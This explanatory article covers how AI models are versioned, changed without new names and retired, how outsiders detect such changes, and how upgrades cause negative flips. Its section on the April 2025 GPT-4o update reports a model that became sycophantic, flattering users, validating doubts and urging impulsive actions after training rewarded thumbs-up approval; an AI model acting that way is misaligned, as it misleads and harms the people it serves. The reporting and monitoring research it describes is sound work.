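# Keeping AI model behaviour consistent across version upgrades and retirements

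## How AI models are versioned, updated and retired

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces a reply one small piece of text at a time. Most people who use the strongest models reach them over the internet without having their own copy, either through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product or work process on a provider's model. A deployment is one particular use of the model, with its own prompts (written instructions to the model), tools, connected software, users and approvals.

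Providers replace their models every few months, sometimes more often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. An upgrade, the replacement of one version by a later one, usually brings a model that is better on average but behaves differently. People and software that had adjusted to the old behaviour then have to adjust again.

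### Weights, configuration and names

The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They determine how probable each possible next piece of text is for any input. The weights change when a provider trains a new model or trains an old one further.

Users interact with a configuration, which is everything behind a model name that shapes its replies. According to Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, this includes the weights, the system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's words), the system that retrieves documents, the classifiers that screen for misuse, the text-generation settings, the hardware and the serving software. A provider can change any of the other parts without changing the weights.

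People outside the provider track model versions by name. A snapshot is a model version that the provider says will not change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's alias chat-latest, for example, points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it in June, August and October 2026. In 2025 Anthropic advised deployers to name a specific version in production, because its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release.

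The form of a model name no longer shows whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, in the same format, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI also uses an undated snapshot name in its strongest public line. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists gpt-6-astra as the model's default snapshot.

Even a snapshot's behaviour can change slightly. Anthropic undertakes not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing name, but it does not count the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic as "configuration". Anthropic acknowledges that changes to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

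### One request, step by step

A real deployment makes it easier to see where change gets in. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a question-answering service at the software company Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for staff in customer contact centres. A request to a service of this kind passes through roughly these stages, though the order differs between providers:

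1. The deployer's software gathers the user's question, finds relevant source texts, and adds a prompt that tells the model to answer only from those texts and to return the answer in XML, a structured format that other software can read. It sends all this to the provider with a model name. Up to here, any change is the deployer's own.
2. The provider's router looks up the name. If the name is an alias that moved overnight, a different model now answers.
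3. The provider fills in whatever settings the request left out. Claude Opus 4.8 answered such requests without a preliminary stretch of reasoning; Claude Opus 5 reasons first unless told otherwise. Anthropic therefore advises deployers to revisit their limit on output length, since the reasoning now counts towards it.
4. Safety classifiers screen the exchange and may block it.
5. The serving software turns text and images into the numerical form that the weights operate on. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug at this stage that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers with image inputs rerun their evaluations.
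6. The sampling logic picks each next piece of text from the probabilities, and the finished reply goes back. The deployer's software extracts the answer from the XML and shows it to a person.

It is hard to observe from outside how much the system behind a model name varies. Ristea and Mavroudis studied this using a code that OpenAI attaches to some replies to identify the system that produced them. Over two months in spring 2026, they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. No name had a stable code, and even the steadiest, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different ones. This is good evidence that pinning a model name does not fix the whole configuration. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and many of the differences may have had no visible effect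 on replies.

### Why a new version behaves differently

Some differences are the purpose of an upgrade. Many others arrive with it, and a deployer may want none of them.

New training data is the most obvious cause of changes in behaviour between versions. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 for that model, compared with June 2026 for its successor, Opus 5.5, so the two can answer a question about recent events differently.

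Post-training is the later stage in which a provider uses examples and feedback to shape how a model follows instructions and addresses people. Because the same weights produce every kind of reply, tuning one behaviour can change others. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as more literal than Opus 4.6, in that it does not extend an instruction from one item to the next unless asked, and as more direct in tone, with fewer emoji. Instructions that helped one model can also hurt the next. Deployers used to tell Claude models to check their work, but Opus 5 does so unprompted, and the old instruction now makes it check too much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question where the user may have expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. This is an improvement for a user who is there to answer, but it may leave work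 unfinished when a process runs overnight unattended.

Defaults also change between versions. The default effort level is "high" for Opus 5 and "medium" for Opus 5.5. Opus 5 also writes longer replies than its predecessors, and lowering its effort level does not reliably shorten them.

Developers also change the rules about what a model should do or refuse. Opus 5 came with cybersecurity classifiers that can refuse a request. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with new guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenage users.

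Providers describe upgrades differently. Anthropic calls Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8 in a guide that also lists two changes that can break existing code. OpenAI told developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's description seems the safer working assumption. By 2023, the company had acknowledged that some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved, and said that customers could pin a version for that reason. A user later copied this statement into the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

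### Who depends on stable behaviour

Individual users build habits around a model as they learn how much to tell it, which answers to double-check and what tone to expect. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that some people find a particular model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable.

Prompts tuned for one model can work less well on its successors. Tursio, whose search product turns plain-language questions into database queries, had tuned its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test in the company's suite. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less, so when a question contained words like "over time", it left out a sorting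 step that the older model had added without being told to. Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. The company could fix this small loss only because it already had a test suite that caught it.

Of everything that depends on a model, software that reads its replies is the most easily broken by a change in behaviour. An extra remark before the answer, which a person would hardly notice, may stop a program that expects a fixed format. GPT-4.5-preview broke Tursio's software by adding messages that the program could not interpret. When Verint looked for a successor to Claude 3 Haiku, it dropped two OpenAI open-weight models early because they could not consistently produce the required XML. Smaller changes can also break software. Newer Claude models keep the line breaks at the end of certain text fields, which older models stripped, and Anthropic warns deployers whose tools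 depend on exact matches to check for this.

Model retirements can prevent researchers from repeating published results. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that 20,575 used a closed model (one available only through its provider) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers used at least one version that its provider had marked for withdrawal, and 34.3% used at least one that no longer ran. These percentages somewhat overstate the damage, since they count a paper even if only one of its several models was affected. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used still ran. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact snapshot, so later readers usually cannot be sure which version produced a result.

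*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that about 42% of model mentions in biomedical abstracts concerned a model already withdrawn at publication or due for withdrawal within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 were published after the model was withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured fifteen models in late May and early June 2026, and ten of them were unavailable by 17 August. Nobody can rerun experiments through the provider once the model is withdrawn, although this doesn't make the published findings false.

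Auditors and regulators have a related difficulty, which depends on whether a model name is stable. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable if it leads to the same configuration in every circumstance (time, place, user) in which someone wants to rely on a finding about the model. If it does not, a finding made under that name is "unbound", meaning that it may be true of the system the auditor tested, but a later party cannot tell whether that system is the one now in use. An auditor who certifies a model before release has this problem from the start, because the public version may differ from the one tested.

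### From release to retirement

OpenAI and Anthropic use similar terms for the stages of a model's life. OpenAI calls a model active, then deprecated, then shut down. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists active, legacy, deprecated and retired, where a "legacy" model will get no more updates and may be the next to be withdrawn. A deprecated model is one whose withdrawal has been announced. It still works until its retirement date, when it stops responding to requests.

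The snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is dated 29 September 2025. Anthropic deprecated the model on 30 September 2026, named Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement, and retired it on 30 November, fourteen months after the snapshot date. A program that still requests it through Anthropic's API now gets an error. The time between announcement and retirement varies by provider and type of model, and it determines how much testing a deployer can do.

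A model's retirement date can also depend on where it is offered. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available through the API, where its remaining snapshots shut down on 14 January 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples.

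Retiring a model ends access to it but does not necessarily delete its weights. Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no date when access ends, because deployers can keep running their own copies.

### Why providers update and who bears the cost

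Providers have good reasons to update and retire models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. A model that is never updated also keeps its faults. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Both the update and its reversal reached users under the same model name, and few users would have wanted OpenAI to withhold the reversal for the sake of consistency.

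Upgrades can also help those who depend on a model. On Verint's internal test set, the model it chose as its main replacement answered correctly more often than the old one, by an estimated 9.8 percentage points (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2), and cost less to run. The old prompt carried over better than Casey and colleagues had expected.

But Verint had to test to find that out, and it reports having to do so about every twelve months for every product built on a retiring model. The provider chooses the retirement date, while the people who depend on the model have to test the replacement, rewrite their prompts and learn how the new model behaves. A researcher whose model is no longer available may have no remedy. Better average performance is of limited help to these users because it can hide negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

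The size of a change, as the provider sees it, does not determine how much it matters. A retained line break makes no difference to someone reading a reply but breaks a program that needs an exact match. A model that asks questions more readily can be helpful in one deployment and hold up work in another. Improvement would be very slow if every upgrade were treated as a new product, but if all upgrades were treated as routine, the people who depend on the model would have to discover the exceptions themselves. The practical question is therefore which changes need only disclosure, which need user training (teaching people to work with the changed system), and which need re-certification, a repeat of the evaluation and approval on which a deployment's permission to operate rests. Aviation authorities face a similar question whenever a manufacturer alters an aircraft that pilots already know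 how to fly, and they answer it with a five-level scale.

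## Changes made without a new version name

No one can grade a change without knowing that it happened. A new snapshot comes with a new name. An unannounced change is a configuration change that the provider makes without a new version name or notice, so deployers have nothing to look up. Providers announce other changes but keep the old name, so anyone who misses the notice sees only different replies.

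### Where such changes come from

Any part of the configuration can change without a new version name. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt for users on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A company can also route requests for one model to another. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Together AI recorded the change in its public changelog, but software that kept requesting the old name got the new model.

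Serving software can also change a model's behaviour. A host may quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that only two disclosed an optimisation that alters replies.

Two people using the same model name at the same time can even get different configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis mention gradual rollouts, country-specific versions, account-specific rules and A/B tests, in which a provider gives a change to some users and compares them with the rest. Most of this is ordinary maintenance.

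### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such change in unusual detail. It launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the following year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the update process. The company first trains the model on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

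The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). Since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the feedback signal probably made the shift larger. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

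OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for skills such as maths and coding and for personality, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. They had little to do with a model that agreed too readily with ordinary ones.
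- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI trusted the good metrics over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was particularly poor at detecting this fault because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just begun to use as a reward. A model that had learned to seek approval would therefore score well on the test.

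The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with an altered system prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

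Afterwards, the company promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. It did not promise to name each update separately, so a user who missed the announcement would still see only "GPT-4o".

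### Faults and product changes at Anthropic

OpenAI meant to change GPT-4o, though not in that direction, but behaviour can also change when a provider intends no change. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and its effect grew in the last week. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. The company said that it never intentionally lowers quality, whether because of demand or for any other reason, and that users' reports helped it find the bugs. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

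In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It explained this in a dialog inside the product, and reversed it on 7 April after users objected.
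2. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every later turn as well, and the model carried on without any record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
3. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Together with other prompt changes, this made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

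The models involved (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and, for the prompt change, Opus 4.7) kept their names. Requests sent directly to the API were unaffected, so two people using Opus 4.6 could get different behaviour depending on which product they used.

Anthropic took weeks to work this out. The changes reached different users at different times, which made them look like a vague general decline. Many staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Weeks of testing had shown no problem with the new system prompt line, but a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo had meanwhile analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching code before editing it towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in Laurenzo's audit, but the symptoms match closely. Anthropic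 has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### What it means for a name to be stable

None of the names in these episodes was stable in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense. Their formal definition of this property, which they call referential stability, has four parts:

- *i* is the identifier, such as "gpt-4o".
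- *r* is the resolution, the mechanism that leads from the name to a particular configuration. For a hosted model, this is the provider's routing.
- *C* is the context in which someone wants to rely on the name, and *c* is a single occasion within it.
- *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that answers to the name on that occasion.

The name is stable, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if there is one configuration *s* such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*. Stability therefore depends on the contexts in *C*, so a name may be stable for one afternoon but unstable over the whole week. For a finding to be "bound", the name must also still lead to a working system. This rules out retired models, whose names are stable only because every request returns the same error.

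Ristea and Mavroudis's definition of stability requires the same configuration every time, but they also say that a name fails when it leads to "materially different" configurations. Moving a model to new hardware violates the first condition but may make no material difference. They do not say how to decide which differences are material, which makes their own experiment harder to interpret.

### Does a changed fingerprint prove changed behaviour?

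Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes from the system_fingerprint field in OpenAI's replies. They sent identical requests in batches of 100 from the same account and location, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The four dated snapshots returned 37, 77, 129 and 163 different codes, though each should have returned only one if a dated snapshot fixed the whole configuration. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's replies.

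The codes did carry some information about which model was answering. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of that snapshot's codes, as expected if the alias pointed to that snapshot. The snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no codes with any other model name.

But a changed code does not prove that behaviour changed. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed the codes, not the text of the replies, and there is some evidence that the model behind a snapshot can remain stable. In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) with a sensitive test of behaviour and detected no changes. They followed one of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December. It is therefore plausible that many of the codes reflect details such as which server handled a request, but the evidence is inconclusive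 because the two studies cover different months and the monitoring study set a high threshold for reporting a change.

An unchanged code would not prove much either, because OpenAI decides what it means. OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface, so outsiders have to examine the model's replies instead.

### How an outsider detects a change

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two different replies to the same prompt are no evidence of a change. An outsider has to compare the whole range of replies before and after. The procedure has five steps:

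1. Fix the probes, meaning a set of prompts and settings that will stay the same. They need not relate to the suspected change. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples and could detect this from the way it continued passages of Wikipedia.
2. Send each probe many times and store the replies. These are a sample from the reference distribution, *P*. To check whether a service has changed over time, *P* comes from that service at an earlier date. To check a company that hosts an open-weight model, *P* can come from the published weights.
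3. Send the same probes later. The new replies are a sample from a distribution *Q*.
4. Measure how far apart the samples are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token (the small piece of text that a model produces at each step) and use this as a measure of similarity. The distance is then the average similarity between two old replies, plus the average similarity between two new replies, minus twice the average similarity between an old reply and a new one. If *P* = *Q*, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.
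5. Check whether chance could explain the distance. Mix all the replies, split them at random into two groups, measure the distance again, and repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If it falls below a limit chosen in advance, the tester concludes that *P* and *Q* differ.

The limit sets the rate of false alarms. With a limit of 0.05, a test that runs every hour would produce about one false alarm a day even if nothing changed, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

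### Three methods compared

Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing needs only the text of a model's replies. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model had been quantised or watermarked, though it did much worse with the mildest reduction in precision. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints that served Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. The test compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights, so these results show departures from the original model, not changes over time.

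Log probability tracking uses more information from each request. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this several times, then averages each candidate's log probability and compares the averages from the two dates. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the random splitting in step 5 is still necessary. The method can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities it needs.

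Token-efficient change detection aims for similar sensitivity from text alone. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights will not alter it. But for some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two or more tokens are tied as the most likely, and any of them may appear. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the best possible test becomes useless on ordinary prompts and extremely sensitive on border inputs.

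Border inputs are easy to find by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. Of 131 fairly cheap endpoints, 78% had at least one. The method then samples about five border inputs 50 times each as a reference and three times each at every check. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws will all give the same one a quarter of the time, which can look like a shift even when the model hasn't changed. In their live trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, which gave some protection against such false alarms.

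| | Model Equality Testing | Log probability tracking | Token-efficient detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text of replies | Log probabilities | First word of the output, including any reasoning |
| Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $146 | $0.14 | About $2.20 |
| Accuracy on small changes (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Results on live services | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months | 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

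The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable. The figures for Model Equality Testing and log probability tracking come from a trial on five small models, and the figure for token-efficient detection comes from a later trial on nine. In the later trial, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The developers of the two cheaper methods ran both trials.

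Changes that these methods find on live services are also hard to confirm. Together AI's changelog directly confirms one of the eight changes found with border inputs. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some of the suspected changes from log probability tracking, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of those two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

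A newer method checks only whether a reseller has substituted a different model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each one. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, reliably distinguished 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, at between $0.003 and $0.048.

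### Why detecting a change does not show whether it matters

All these methods test whether *P* equals *Q*. They don't test whether anyone would mind the difference, and the distance between *P* and *Q* is a poor guide to that. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama models on programming tasks, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In one pair, both versions failed nearly everything, but the distance was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

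Greater sensitivity does not help with this. A test that can detect one step of training may also react to new hardware, and log probability tracking cannot tell the two apart. Miao and colleagues varied only a model's instructions and settings. Minor variations often triggered an alert for some models, but some that they classed as large never did for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Passing a test is therefore weak reassurance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resellers, warns that a pass covers only the sampled prompts and does not certify that the reseller is serving the right model. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, so a probe that sends one message to the API would not have triggered it. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, a check that sends 15 requests will miss it 86% of the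 time.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the probes and answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some probes secret and replacing them regularly. For high-stakes audits they prefer cryptographic attestation, in which the provider runs the model on protected hardware that signs each reply, tying it to a particular configuration. Attestation would expose any change to the signed configuration, but it requires the provider's cooperation and would give the same signal for a harmless software patch as for new weights.

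An alarm is therefore mainly a reason for deployers to rerun their own tests. Someone probing ChatGPT in late April 2025 might well have noticed by Friday the 25th that GPT-4o had changed. To find out that it had become sycophantic, they would have had to ask it questions that invited flattery and compare its answers with its earlier ones.

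## Measuring what an upgrade changes

The surest way to find out what an upgrade changes is to give both versions the same cases and compare their answers one by one. Providers and researchers often report only each version's total score, which can rise even when the new version fails at things the old one did well.

### Why a higher score can hide losses

Suppose a deployer has 1,000 test cases with known answers. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850. A case-by-case comparison might look like this:

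| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The old version scores 800 out of 1,000 on a test, and the new version scores 850. The new version corrects 110 of the old version's mistakes (positive flips) and makes 60 new ones (negative flips), for a net gain of 50, or 5 percentage points. The two scores alone are not enough to work out the number of negative flips, because any number from 0 to 150 is consistent with them.

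Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways:

- As a share of all cases: 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%.
- As a share of the cases that the old version got right: 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%.

Dividing the 6% by the old version's accuracy (0.8) gives the 7.5%. The 6% is easy to compare with a change in accuracy because both are shares of all cases, but the 7.5% is closer to what a user notices because it measures how much of what used to work has stopped working. The two figures can differ widely when the old version was weak. If it had got only 200 cases right, 60 negative flips would still be 6% of all cases, but 30% of those it got right.

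Papers differ in which rate they use. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers, calculated as a share of all cases. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai et al., 2021) and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) used the same rate for language models. *MUSCLE* also describes "backward trust compatibility", the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example this is 92.5%, and the new version gets the other 7.5% wrong.

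Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative rate, which accounts for both versions' accuracy. If their mistakes were unrelated, one would expect negative flips on 0.8 × 0.15 = 12% of cases. The actual rate is 6%, half of that, so the relative rate is 0.5.

### Early evidence on negative flips

Yan and colleagues showed that two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. They compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would produce 5.2% negative flips with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker model, with ResNet-152 produced about 3% negative flips.

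Xie and colleagues found the same in language tasks. When they replaced one version of the language model BERT with various others, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on average, and at least 1.98% of cases flipped from right to wrong in every comparison they highlighted. In one test, on judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, they changed only the random seed. Accuracy stayed at 86.03%, but 4.17% of cases flipped from right to wrong.

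Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied models that deployers were using through an API. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family detect toxic comments, with four prompts and two datasets, and treated each pair of models as a possible upgrade. Accuracy fell for 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model. Across all upgrades, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

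The effect of an upgrade also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples. A deployer who tested only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Separating a real flip from randomness

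Because a model's replies vary randomly, a comparison can show flips that the upgrade didn't cause. If an unchanged model answers a case correctly 80% of the time, comparing two single runs will show a negative flip, from right to wrong, 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2).

Repeated sampling deals with this by giving each version a success rate on each case. A fall from 20 correct answers out of 20 to none is a real flip, whereas a fall from 12 to 9 could easily be chance. Checking 1,000 cases this way requires a stricter significance threshold than 0.05 because, as with hourly monitoring, running many tests produces more false alarms.

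Ma and colleagues ran each case 20 times with some randomness switched on. In 63.8% of the negative flips, the model gave the same answer every time, so most of the flips came from confident answers rather than from cases where the model's answer varied between two labels.

A cheaper check is to run the old version twice and compare the results. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If two runs of the old version in the 1,000-case example produced 15 apparent negative flips, chance might explain about a quarter of the 60. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did a similar check with opinion-survey questions put to GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. Between the March and June 2023 versions, 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs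 of the June version on 7.0%, so randomness could explain only a small part of the change.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) found that regrouping the requests changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies in open-ended chat. An upgrade that altered 5% of chat replies would be very hard to distinguish from this noise.

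### Newer models as judges of search results

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested upgrades with much more recent models. Search companies and researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Yu and colleagues had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade passages from two public test sets, released in 2019 and 2020, that people had already graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. They set the temperature to zero and used the same prompts for every version.

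They used two prompts:

- UMBRELA asks the model to consider the query and the passage and give a grade directly.
- EXAM first has a model write a set of questions for each query. The judging model then rates how well the passage answers each one, and a formula turns these ratings into a grade. Yu and colleagues had the earliest version in each family write the questions and kept them for all later versions, so that only the judge changed.

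The table gives the share of grades that exactly matched the human grade on the 2019 set, and the negative flips on both sets combined.

| Upgrade | Exact match, UMBRELA | Exact match, EXAM | Negative flips, UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% | 2.3% |
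| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% | 6.7% |

Upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini made results much worse with one prompt and better with the other. Gemini Flash Lite improved with each release under both prompts, but upgrading from 3.1 to 3.5 still produced 5.7% negative flips with the UMBRELA prompt. The lowest negative flip rate, 2.3%, was between two Gemini Flash versions released within a few months of each other.

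Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments, but it must be a share of all judgments. GPT-4o mini was right at most 60.3% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgments would have lowered exact match by less than 17 points, and exact match fell by 20. The actual loss was therefore close to half of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 lost more than a quarter of Llama 3's correct judgments, even though it was far more accurate overall.

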